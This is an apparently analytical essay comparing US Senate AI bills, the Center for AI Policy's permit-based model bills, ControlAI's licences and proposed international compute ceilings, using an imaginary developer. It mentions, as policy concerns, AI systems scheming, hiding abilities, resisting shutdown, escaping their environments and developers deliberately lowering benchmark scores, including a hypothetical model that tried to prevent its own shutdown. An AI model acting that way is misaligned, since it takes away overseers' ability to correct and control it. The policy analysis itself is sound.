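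The bill also dropped the April outline's notice before training. Owners of data centres with a peak capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, about that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would have to report where the sites are and who owns them. Chip sellers and cloud providers would have to check their foreign customers. The office would know where a large run could take place, but it might not learn that one had begun. The developer's reports on safety standards could provide some warning, depending on the timetable the Commerce Department chose.

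The senators introduced the bill two weeks before that Congress ended. Romney retired from the Senate, and AGORA lists the bill as defunct.

### S.2938 and testing without a pass mark, September 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations.

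Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it needed for its tests, which might include source code, training data and model weights. The programme would run classified tests, employ red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and send each developer a report on the risks it found.

The bill does not require government clearance, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described it that way. It bars a company from deploying a system unless the company is "in compliance with" the duties to take part and to supply information. A developer that cooperates has met those duties whatever the tests find. If the Energy Department concluded that a model would help a novice make a nerve agent, the developer would receive a report saying so and could release the model the same day. The bill does not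 require anyone to publish the report, so the developer might not even face the public pressure on which OpenAI's 2026 blueprint relies.

An official might still be able to delay a release, because the bill does not define taking part and sets no deadline for the tests. The department could argue that a developer has not taken part until testing is finished, and then test slowly. *Review* (2025), a commentary from Chemical Facility Security News, a blog on industrial security rules, notes that the bill gives the department no actual regulatory oversight. But it calls the plan a de facto regulatory scheme, because developers must supply information or pay a penalty, and predicts that the plan would grow into active regulation. The prediction is plausible, but a developer that had handed over everything asked of it would have a strong case in court against an official who used delay to block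 a release.

The bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day, whereas $1 million was the maximum under S.5616, and it includes no prison term. As in S.5616, to deploy means to provide access outside the developer's custody, so in-house use does not depend on compliance. However, the duties to take part and supply information apply regardless of deployment and carry the same fine. They cover anyone who develops a covered system for sale or use across state or national borders, and the bill counts steps towards starting a training run as development. The Energy Department could therefore demand the weights of an unreleased model, whereas S.5616's office could do so only once the developer wanted to deploy it.

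#### Loss of control, superintelligence and licensing

The 2025 bill covers the dangers that MIRI had found missing. Its programme would gather data on how likely a system is to escape control, to scheme (deceive the people in charge of it, for instance by hiding its abilities) or to resist being shut down. It would also study threats to infrastructure, civil liberties and jobs. Some definitions are very loose. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that exceeds a word limit would qualify. Such a broad definition would be unworkable as a reason to refuse a licence, but it does little harm in a programme that only collects data.

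S.2938 is also the only one of the four texts to mention artificial superintelligence. Its definition has three parts, and a system must have, or be easy to modify to have, all of them:

- It can work effectively by itself for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human performance in most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

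The programme in S.2938 would help Congress judge whether systems of this kind were likely to emerge. It would also develop options for "preventing or managing" them, "including potential nationalization", but Congress would have to pass another law to carry out any of these options. The bill itself does not ban such systems, a step that would cap capability at about human level.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal called for a licence in 2023, but their 2025 bill would instead have the Secretary of Energy recommend what a licence should require. The recommendations would form part of a plan for permanent oversight that also covers standards and certification. The Secretary would send the plan to Congress within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The bill's programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

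The bill stayed in the Senate Commerce Committee. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors, one from each party. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published a much larger draft law that included the same Energy Department programme. *The Trump America AI Act Is a Disaster*, a critique by the think tank FAI, calls it strange that the draft would establish CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing testing unit, in law and also create a separate evaluator at another department, without added money.

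Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into websites and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly about threats to human survival. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, signalled that the House would not act before a recess that ran past the November election. Solender reported that President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists three Senate proposals that month: Hawley's bill, Kennedy's bill and a ban on superintelligence sought by Senator Bernie Sanders. None had a date for a vote.

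### One training run under the four texts

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, plans a general-purpose model with 10^27 FLOP of training compute, ten times the threshold in the three later texts. The run takes about 96 days on 300,000 chips as fast as the H100, at 40% utilisation. Larkspur starts on 1 January and finishes in early April. Its own researchers use the model for the next six months to help design a successor. In October, Larkspur wants to sell access to the public.

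Suppose testers also find, before the sale, that the model has tried to prevent its own shutdown and that it gives useful help with a biological weapon because Larkspur's safeguards are easy to get around.

| | Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Romney group's framework, 2024 | S.5616, 2024 | S.2938, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties before the run | Hold a company licence, on the stricter reading | Notify the overseer; adopt safeguards | Report the data centre; perhaps adopt safeguards | Perhaps join the testing programme |
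| Power to stop the run | Only by denying Larkspur its company licence | None | None | None |
| Six months of in-house use | Open to a licensed company | No licence needed | No limit | No limit, but the Energy Department can demand the weights |
| Help with a biological weapon | Depends on rules still to be written | Refuse the licence or allow only a narrow release | May prohibit release | Report to Larkspur |
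| Resistance to shutdown | Depends on rules still to be written | Not a ground for refusal | Not a ground for refusal | Report to Larkspur |

These answers would be the same if Larkspur used 10^28 or 10^29 FLOP. All four texts have a trigger of some kind, but above it the size of a run doesn't affect what an official may decide. Larkspur could also fix the biological problem with better safeguards. The Romney group's overseer, or the office in S.5616, would then have no reason to keep the model off the market, even if it were the most capable model in the world.

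Under S.5616, the first decision about this model could come in October, nine months after training began and six months after Larkspur's staff started using it. By then Larkspur might be training the successor. A prohibition would cost Larkspur its sales, which is a real incentive to build safeguards early, but the model would still exist and the research would continue. If Larkspur never sold access, the office would have nothing to prohibit.

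Of the Senate proposals, only the 2023 framework could have prevented the January run, and only if Larkspur had no licence. A company with a sound testing programme and well-kept incident reports would have had one. The oversight body could have stopped such a company from training this model only through a licence condition limiting each run, and the framework contains no such condition.

### Whether the senators retreated from licensing development

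Each successive proposal gives the government less power over developers. Blumenthal and Hawley first proposed requiring companies to hold a licence to work on advanced models. The Romney group's outline required only a notice and safeguards at the training stage, and a licence only for release. The group's bill then dropped the notice and replaced the release licence with a veto that an official could choose to use, while S.2938 has no veto.

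This sequence could mislead because it mixes two groups of senators who wanted different things. Comparing each group's bill with its own earlier outline is fairer and gives the same result. Both groups dropped the licence when they had to write an actual bill. Blumenthal and Hawley went from a licence to a testing programme in two years, and the Romney group went from a licence to an optional prohibition in eight months.

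Blumenthal and Hawley gave up less than it may seem when they dropped their 2023 licensing proposal, for two reasons. First, the proposal amounted to a paragraph, with no numerical threshold, no penalty and no account of what an applicant would have to prove. Second, S.2938 is more demanding in some respects. It would let the government obtain the weights of unreleased models, treat loss of control as a danger worth measuring, and require the Energy Department to make recommendations on licensing within a year. Someone who thinks the government must learn how to test models before it licenses them could regard that as the right order. Senator Hawley's office presented the bill as a way to track safety concerns and ensure "real transparency", which is a fair description of a fact-finding law.

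The Senate proposals still clearly moved away from licensing companies and model releases. They had never included a licence for training, since no Senate text of these years would have let an official refuse permission for a particular training run.

In 2026 some senators moved back towards control of releases. John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Under the bill, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Sixteen months earlier, Cruz had invited Altman to condemn prior approval. The negotiators had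 not settled how much power the government would have, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, notes that they had published no text. The reported terms concern release, as the Romney group's bill did.

On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to the Senate. In the letter, which ARI published, the coalition asks for binding standards set by the government and for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The second request would partly close the gap for in-house use, since examiners would look at Larkspur's model in April instead of October. The coalition does not ask for approval before training.

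By the end of the month the negotiations had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he and Klobuchar did not yet agree on a bill (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Any committee vote would have to wait until the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

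## The Center for AI Policy's model bills and their training permits

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, backed Hawley and Blumenthal's framework. In 2024 it went further than any senator by drafting a bill that would let an official refuse permission for a particular training run.

The Center had stated its aims openly in its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*. Its founders wrote that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years to avoid a catastrophe. To do that, governments would need to secure computing resources, understand the risks and be ready to shut projects down. The founders wanted regulation to build that capacity.

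The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 was model legislation, a finished text that any member of Congress could introduce. The Center for AI Policy first published the draft that March on a web page, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), which presents it as a companion to a 284-page action plan by the company Gladstone AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2024), a clause-by-clause reading, gives the fullest account of the bill's contents. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and favours firm rules for frontier models, thought the bill serious, thoughtful and flawed.

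The bill calls its licences permits. A new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would issue them.

### Four tiers and a duty to stop

The bill sorts AI systems by how much they should worry the government:

- Low concern: systems that are unlikely to pose major security risks. At first this means any system whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP. The developer has no duties.
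- Medium concern: systems with a small chance of acquiring a dangerous capability, such as speeding up the development of bioweapons. At first this means 10^24 FLOP or more, unless the system meets the test for a higher tier. The developer registers its plans and tests the model every month.
- High concern: systems that have at least one dangerous capability, or that are at or very near the frontier. The developer needs permits.
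- Extremely high concern: a class that the agency would define later.

Before training a medium-concern model, the developer would have to give the agency a plan stating who would do the work, where, for what purpose and the maximum compute they would use. The plan would also have to include the model's final scores on benchmarks (standard tests) that the agency chooses. Mowshowitz found this odd because an untrained model has no scores, but the drafters presumably meant predicted scores.

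If a model reaches 80% during training on any benchmark listed in the bill, the developer must report the result and stop. The model then counts as high-concern, and the developer can continue training it only with a permit, so the bill does not cap capability at 80%. The pause would also give the agency a partly trained model to examine, so it would not have to rely on a forecast alone.

Monthly tests work much better for small developers than for large ones. With 2,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, at 40% utilisation, a developer takes about two weeks to reach 10^24 FLOP and adds roughly 2 × 10^24 each month. Larkspur, the imaginary developer with 300,000 such chips, would reach 10^24 in under two and a half hours and could add about 3 × 10^26 between tests. A company of that size should normally apply for a permit at the outset, because its model is likely to be near the frontier. But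 if Larkspur misjudged its model, or pretended to, the monthly test could come far too late. The drafters could have avoided this by requiring a test each time a developer used a set amount of compute.

Mowshowitz thought 10^24 FLOP was too low a starting point for the medium tier. He also disliked that the agency's annual review of the high-concern thresholds covers only whether they are adequate, and wanted it to cover whether they are still necessary too.

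### Four permits for one model

A developer of a high-concern model would need a separate permit at each of four stages.

| Permit | What it covers | What the agency would weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One particular collection of chips | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One particular system | Declared capabilities, the forecast behind them, compute budget, plans for surprises |
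| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights | Customers' identities, protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | One final version, for a specific set of users | Alignment, traceability, ability to monitor the model and shut it down, catastrophic risks |

A substantial change to the chips, the model or the group of users would require a new application. Existing systems would be exempt.

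The permit for weights is the most unusual of the four, and it covers in-house use, which S.5616 did not. A company would need permission even to possess the weights, and anyone who used or improved a frontier model without a permit would commit an offence. Larkspur would have needed the agency's consent for its six months of private research with its new model.

Developers of specialised systems could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Neil Chilson, the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the bill in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, writing that the agency would govern everything from weather forecasting to weapons. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, replied in his *Letter to the Editor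 of Reason Magazine* (2024) that the bill explicitly exempts weather models. In Mowshowitz's reading, both men overstated their case, because the maker of a large weather model would still have to fill in a form, but only a short one.

The fast track could also let through the wrong models. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, warned that a powerful model trained for a narrow task might acquire broad abilities. To predict supply and demand very well, for example, a model might have to learn to forecast much of what happens in the world. Mowshowitz similarly argued that the underlying system's capabilities are what matter, and that its stated purpose is a poor guide to them.

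### What a developer would have to show before training

For a training permit, the agency would consider how far the applicant had:

- specified the maximum capabilities it intends the model to have, and explained why those are safe
- supplied a theory that predicts how the model's capabilities will develop
- planned what to do if the model departs from the prediction, including a full halt to training and a report to the government
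- fixed a compute budget and a schedule
- guarded against the model's escape during training, and against intruders
- settled who in the company and in government will receive what information, and when

Suppose Larkspur predicts that its model will score 40% on a biology test halfway through the run and 55% at the end, but the model scores 60% at the halfway point. Larkspur's theory has failed, and the model has already exceeded its declared maximum. Larkspur should now carry out its plan, which might mean pausing, telling the agency and finding out why. The training authorisation in *Certified Safe* relies on similar predictions.

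The declared maximum acts as a small cap on each run, but Larkspur chooses the level and can ask for a higher one next time. The bill also lets the agency attach conditions to a permit, such as outside audits, insurance, attempts by hired experts to break into the developer's systems, and limits on compute. Larkspur's promise to halt would be strongest if the agency made it a permit condition, because knowingly breaking a condition would be a felony.

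The bill is less clear about how well an applicant must score. The agency would write rules for scoring applications and update them as needed, but the bill sets no pass mark and makes none of the training criteria compulsory. A developer with a weak theory and excellent security might get a permit. Mowshowitz objected strongly to this. He did not want officials to grant a permit for meeting seven criteria out of ten, and he thought many of the criteria should be firm requirements. He also worried that a developer might gather a great deal of expensive equipment and aim for the highest possible score with no idea what would satisfy the agency.

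The agency would also score applicants on their record in forecasting capabilities, their resources, their reputation and their willingness to carry out their plans. Mowshowitz concluded that a company could follow every rule and still be denied a permit. He feared that officials might use this discretion to shut out newcomers or people they disliked, and gave Elon Musk as an example.

But he also saw why the drafters wanted the agency to have discretion. Companies can find ways around any fixed list of rules, and a list strict enough to stop a determined evader would heavily burden everyone else. Mowshowitz was uneasy about the bill's answer but admitted he did not know a better one. Discretion matters even more to anyone who wants a ceiling on capability, because the bill sets no limit on what a developer may train, so any limit would have to come from the agency's judgement.

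### One application from filing to court

Larkspur files for a training permit on 1 January. The agency randomly selects a panel of three "AI Judges", the bill's term for human officials appointed by the agency's head. Private technical evaluators help them. The panel has 60 days to decide, so Larkspur should hear by early March. It can approve the run, approve it with conditions, ask for revisions or refuse.

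The bill acknowledges that the agency may lack the capacity to meet this deadline. If the agency missed it, Larkspur would have to wait, unless the agency treated its lack of response as approval. Under OpenAI's 2026 blueprint, by contrast, a missed deadline favours the developer.

If the panel refuses, Larkspur can go to an appeal board, which has a fixed membership and may consider the whole question afresh. If Larkspur loses there too, it can go to court.

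Mowshowitz thought this procedure guarded against the wrong mistake. Criminal courts give a defendant several chances because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person. The bill gives the extra chances to the company, but he thought an AI agency's worst error would be to approve a dangerous model. He would have preferred a lower standard for approval and fewer chances to meet it.

Suppose the panel, the appeal board and the court each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a certain dangerous run. The chance that the run goes ahead rises from 20% with the panel alone to 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%, if the company can appeal to both the board and the court. The true increase would probably be smaller, since a board that has read the panel's reasons is not independent of it and a court may defer to the agency. But because panels are chosen at random, a company that lost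 could also revise its application slightly, file again and hope for a more lenient panel. Mowshowitz saw no easy remedy for that.

Robins was happier with the procedure, arguing that it favoured refusal. The bill gives a second senior official legal standing to challenge the agency's head for not being cautious enough, so the company is not the only party that can contest a decision. Robins worried, however, that confidentiality rules could hinder that official. One commenter on *RTFB* suggested a committee of mostly technical members, with judges intervening only to ensure that the process was fair.

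### Section 9 and extremely high-concern systems

Section 9 comes closer to a ceiling than anything in the Senate texts. The agency would have 12 months from the bill's passage to define an "extremely high-concern" AI system and 30 months to set the requirements for deploying one. In setting them, it would have to take five things into account:

- whether the system's architecture is fundamentally safe
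- whether there is a mathematical proof that the system is robustly aligned
- whether the system is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction
- whether it is inherently unable to copy itself without human help
- whether it is inherently unable to speed up science or engineering enough to endanger national security

Mowshowitz answered no for every condition on the list, though he allowed that a new architecture or new research on proofs might change the first two answers. The last three conditions are close to contradictory, because a system that can't help with weapons, copy itself or speed up research is not very capable, and Mowshowitz remarked that the agency would presumably have misclassified it. A developer could rarely satisfy these conditions by adding safeguards, because they concern what the system can do at all.

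Section 9 would work as a ceiling if the agency treated the five points as requirements, but the bill only tells the agency to take them into account. An official could decide that four out of five is enough, or that good monitoring makes up for a missing proof. The level of the ceiling would also depend entirely on a definition that the drafters left blank, so nobody could know how much the bill would restrict until a year after Congress had passed it. Mowshowitz compared this gap to those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety policies, and complained that the bill could end up demanding far too much or far too little.

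Mowshowitz took section 9 to mean that a developer would not be allowed "to create or deploy" a system beyond the agency's limit, but by his own account of the text, the requirements apply only to deployment. Section 9 does not forbid training an extremely high-concern system, and it adds nothing to the criteria for a training permit.

The agency could still stop the training by other means. Suppose Larkspur's application declares a maximum capability in the extremely high-concern class. The panel could refuse the permit because it finds the safety explanation inadequate, and it would have a good argument, since Larkspur could not deploy the model. If Larkspur trained the model under a permit for something weaker, the agency could refuse to let it keep the weights. Both refusals would be a matter of judgement, though, and a more sympathetic panel could let Larkspur train the model and keep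 it for research.

#### Rules that are easier to tighten than to loosen

Agencies can loosen a capability cap as well as tighten it, so the drafters tried to make loosening harder. A commenter on *RTFB* described section 6, on rule-making, as a one-way ratchet, because the agency could make permits harder to get almost at will but would have to make formal findings before making them easier to get. Courts could set aside a stricter definition or scoring rule only on clear and convincing evidence that setting it aside would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

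The ratchet makes some sense if the goal is to cap capability, because a limit set in FLOP has to keep falling as algorithms improve, and the agency could lower it without waiting for Congress.

One part of section 6 is hard to defend. When Congress strikes down an agency's rule, the agency normally may not issue another that is substantially the same. The Center's bill would treat a rule as different if at least one important threshold or consequence changed by 20%. If Congress rejected a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the agency could reissue the rule with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^24. Mowshowitz, who defended much of the bill, called this shenanigans and wanted the provision removed. The commenter on *RTFB* complained more broadly that the bill contained at least 50 measures never before tried in federal law. With so many experiments at once, legislators would struggle to tell which one had caused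 a failure.

### Penalties and emergency powers

The bill sets prison terms of 10 to 25 years for the most serious offences. These include training a model after the agency has refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, knowingly lying in an application and defying an emergency order. Less serious offences carry six months to a year in prison, along with fines.

Mowshowitz noticed that the penalties encourage the wrong behaviour. A developer that applies for a permit, is refused and trains anyway commits a felony, but one that never applies commits only a misdemeanour. He also thought it plainly wrong that deliberately lowering a model's benchmark score to escape scrutiny is only a misdemeanour. The monthly tests and the 80% rule depend on honest scores, and a company with billions of dollars at stake might accept a small risk of a short prison sentence for one employee.

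The emergency powers are much broader than those in the permit system. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year but would need Congress to extend it. During an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware and order a general moratorium. A moratorium would stop even developers that held valid permits and had broken no rules. It would hold capability at whatever level the industry had reached for as long as it lasted.

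Chilson called these powers dictatorial and wrote that the agency's head could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. Green-Lowe replied that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. That is a significant correction, but two months is still a long time for one official to be able to close an industry. Mowshowitz also disliked states of emergency, but he thought the president must have some lawful way to stop an AI project that poses an imminent threat, and he asked critics for a better idea.

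Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, proposed in July 2026, is narrower. According to her office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or in-house use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and each renewal would require a new written finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

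Chilson also objected that the agency could halt research if a model with a permit "proves too competent", which is a fair description of the training permit's purpose.

### Open models

Mowshowitz counted eight considerations for a deployment permit and thought an open-weights model must fail five of them, because its developer cannot trace its use, shut it down or stop others from modifying it. He concluded that a high-concern model with open weights would have to be illegal if officials took the criteria seriously.

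The bill forbids automatic decisions about open models and requires the agency to weigh their benefits, such as transparent and collaborative development, against the danger that nobody could withdraw them. Chilson complained that open-source projects would have to identify all their users. Green-Lowe answered that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. Neither point addresses the complaint, because a developer that paid no fees and was treated fairly would still have to keep track of strangers who had downloaded its model.

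### The Responsible AI Act of 2025

The Center published a new version of its model bill in April 2025, after Republicans had taken control of the White House and Congress. In an appeal for donations that May, Green-Lowe described it as friendlier to Republicans because it gave more work to private auditors and less to the bureaucracy. The bill exempts narrow systems and developers that spend less than $1 billion on training, according to the Center for AI Policy (2025).

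A developer covered by the new bill would hire independent auditors, who would have to confirm that its model had adequate safeguards against a catastrophe. A federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit. It could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit, or block deployment if it found the audit unsatisfactory.

The bill no longer appears to require a training permit. The Center's announcement mentions permits only for deployment, and Green-Lowe's detailed description of the bill gives the office power to block deployment but does not mention approving training runs. Neither mentions a special class of extremely high-concern systems. Larkspur could therefore begin its training run in January without anyone's permission, and would not need the office's approval until it wanted to deploy the model.

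The audits would still improve on the voluntary evaluations of the time. Green-Lowe explained that outside evaluators had little bargaining power because companies did not have to let them in. Many evaluators tested a preview version that lacked some of the final model's abilities, and they often had to hurry. If the government could block a deployment over a poor audit, a company would have a strong reason to give auditors the real model and enough time.

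The new exemption would cover more capable models as training became cheaper. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Bengio and colleagues estimate, a model that cost more than $6 billion to train would cost $1 billion two years later, even if chip prices did not fall. The bill would let the office revise its technical thresholds by regulation, so the office could correct for this if it acted in time.

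Other parts of the 2024 bill survived in a milder form. Large data centres would have to meet security standards and identify their customers, and wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. The government would keep emergency powers over an AI system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control, with compensation for innocent parties. It might be able to use those powers on a training run that had already gone badly wrong, but not to check runs routinely before they began.

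The Center's *Model Legislation* (2025) calls the new bill "something like the minimum set of policies" needed for a reasonable chance of survival. The Center was still worried about training, but Green-Lowe gave a political reason for not proposing a ban or pause on superintelligence research. When he and his colleagues raised the idea with congressional staff, they got blank stares and the meeting soon ended, but they were invited back when they proposed compulsory audits. He thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better, if governments could agree on one and enforce it. He also conceded that the bill could not permanently prevent developers from deploying superintelligence.

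Green-Lowe defended the 2025 bill partly as preparation. If the government decided to halt advanced AI research tomorrow, he argued, it would not know who owned the chips, who was leasing the data centres or which models counted as advanced, and hiring people to find out would take months. The bill would have those people at work already, so that a later Congress could order a halt and expect it to be carried out. The Center had about $150,000 left when he made his appeal, and it closed before it could press the case.

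## ControlAI's licences and fixed compute limits

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill left an agency to decide which systems were too dangerous to deploy. Other advocates have specified the limits themselves. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, lists abilities that no AI should be allowed to have, while others set a maximum number of computing operations.

ControlAI has written several versions of its plan for different governments. The international version, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators with the power to license. For the US, ControlAI would move the institute now called CAISI out of the Commerce Department, put it under commissioners from both parties, and fund it with industry fees. It sent much the same plan to the White House in March 2025 in its *Response to Office of Science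 and Technology Policy RFI*.

### Three licences

A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for the EU's extra duties. Larkspur, the imaginary developer with 300,000 chips, would pass that threshold in about 23 hours. To get the licence, Larkspur would submit a detailed plan for reducing its model's risks, including a procedure for shutting the system down if the danger became unacceptable. The international version ties these plans to the promises AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. ControlAI does not explain how good a plan must be, how long the regulator has to decide or where a refused company could appeal. The Center's bill covered the last two points in detail.

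Data centres and cloud providers that operate above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. About 100 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost roughly $3 million at 2025 prices, reach that limit. S.5616, the Romney group's bill, would have required reports only from sites a thousand times faster. A hundred H100s at 40% utilisation would take nearly eight years to perform 10^25 operations, so most of the smaller licence holders could never host a run that needs a training licence. The low limit makes more sense if the worry is a developer who rents chips from many providers at once.

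The application licence is for companies that build products on a licensed model. In the US version, they would declare each product's purpose and sector, and the regulator would automatically approve any product that closely resembled one already licensed and added no significant capability. ControlAI included this licence to stop a company from training a dangerous general-purpose model and then seeking approval for only one harmless use of it. The licence would cover far more companies than any other proposed so far, since thousands of firms build on a few models, and somebody would have to judge whether each product added significant capability.

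### Abilities that no licence would allow

ControlAI adds four prohibitions, which apply even to models too small to need a training licence:

- Superintelligence: an AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- Unbounded AI: nobody may develop or deploy a system without a safety case, which here means a robust argument that the AI won't use its dangerous capabilities.
- Breakout: an AI must not escape its designated environment. It must not reach outside networks either, even with authorisation, if the regulator considers the extent of that access unsafe.
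- AI that improves AI: an AI system should not improve or develop other AI systems.

The rule on superintelligence is a ceiling, because no safeguard would make such a system lawful. A developer can satisfy the rule on unbounded AI with a good enough safety case. But if nobody can yet write a convincing one for a very capable system, this rule might stop more models, and sooner, than the ban on superintelligence.

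ControlAI's ceiling is also higher than its warnings suggest. In its letter to the White House, it compared building artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, to building the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. But its first prohibition covers only AI that surpasses people, so ControlAI would have to rely on the other three to stop a system that merely matched them.

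Under the international version of the breakout rule, an AI must not "be able to" escape, so a regulator could test for the ability and act before an escape happened. The US version states only that an AI "must not escape", so a model doesn't break the rule until it escapes.

Under the international version, a regulator could respond to a violation by withdrawing the developer's licences, deleting its AI systems and pursuing criminal charges. A developer that stays below 10^25 FLOP and owns few chips might not hold a licence for the regulator to withdraw. It would also have no reason to contact the regulator before training, so the regulator could enforce the prohibitions only after the model existed.

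### *A Narrow Path* and its compute limits

The licences and prohibitions also appear in *A Narrow Path*, a longer, three-phase plan that ControlAI published in 2024. In the first phase, countries would pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. These laws would forbid AI from improving AI, require systems to stay predictable and inside their environments, and restrict work on superintelligence. The second phase would create international institutions to keep the laws in force despite rivalry between states, and the third would develop the science needed to build powerful AI under human control.

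*A Narrow Path* also appears to set a numerical ceiling, which the briefs do not. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements, including one by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI that is almost certainly *A Narrow Path*. That plan requires a licence or monitoring above 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s, as the briefs do, and prohibits anything above 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s.

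The limit on speed could be much stricter than the limit on total compute. If it applies to whole computing clusters, as the compute licence does, the largest lawful cluster would have about 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it would perform 10^19 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second and take almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. In one year it could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, an eighth of the limit on total compute. Larkspur's planned run of 10^27 FLOP would be just within that limit, but its data centre would run at 30 times the speed limit.

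The prohibition on AI that improves AI drew the sharpest criticism when ControlAI presented the plan on an online forum. One reader thought it covered few dangers that the other rules missed, and expected it to be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. ControlAI's side replied that most ordinary software would be exempt, because the rule applies only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by a mathematical search rather than written by people. Another reader pointed out that developers use such a search to find the weights of ChatGPT and nearly every other useful model.

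The second objection seems right. The definition protects ordinary programmers but does little for AI developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic both now say AI is speeding up their work. A regulator that enforced the rule literally would have to stop research the leading companies already do every day.

### Other published ceilings

Miotti had proposed a much lower ceiling a year earlier in *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a paper for that year's AI Safety Summit in the UK. The proposal would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP everywhere except inside a new international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). This would cap what companies may build, but MAGIC could go further once its researchers and world leaders had strong evidence that it was safe.

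A company could train a smaller model above a "danger threshold" if it convinced a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. A companion draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, sets that threshold at 10^21 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil suggest that a company could, for example, prove that bypassing the model's safeguards would cost more than $100,000. They admit that experts do not know how to show that a model is safe, so a strict regulator might refuse nearly everything in this range as well.

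ControlAI's reasons for choosing 10^24 are weak. It cites GPT-4's test scores, forecasts by heads of AI companies and a 1998 estimate of when computers would match the processing power of the brain. These might persuade a government to be cautious, but none is a reason to choose 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed higher limits in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. In its chapter *How to not build AGI*, he calls for hard caps of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any AI output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a model runs. Developers below the caps would need licences, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

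Aguirre's appendices set out how to count compute. If a company trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the compute for both counts towards the small model's total. The European Commission leaves out the large model's compute, which under a ceiling would let a developer report a lower total without using less compute. Aguirre would not count the compute used for discarded trial models.

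MIRI, the research institute that had commented on the Romney group's outline, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It therefore combines a full training licence with a fixed compute ceiling. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the developer would hand over its code, data and compute estimate, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree to the run. Officials could pause the run if its results alarmed them.

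| Proposal | Ceiling | What it covers | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | Training anywhere outside MAGIC | MAGIC |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s | All compute behind an AI output, and the speed of running a model | An international agency |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | New training worldwide; older models stay in use | The coalition of states, led by the US and China |

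The ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around $1 million, so a run of 10^27 would cost about $1 billion at the same price per operation. The higher ceiling affects only a few of the richest firms in the world, while the lower one also affects universities and small companies.

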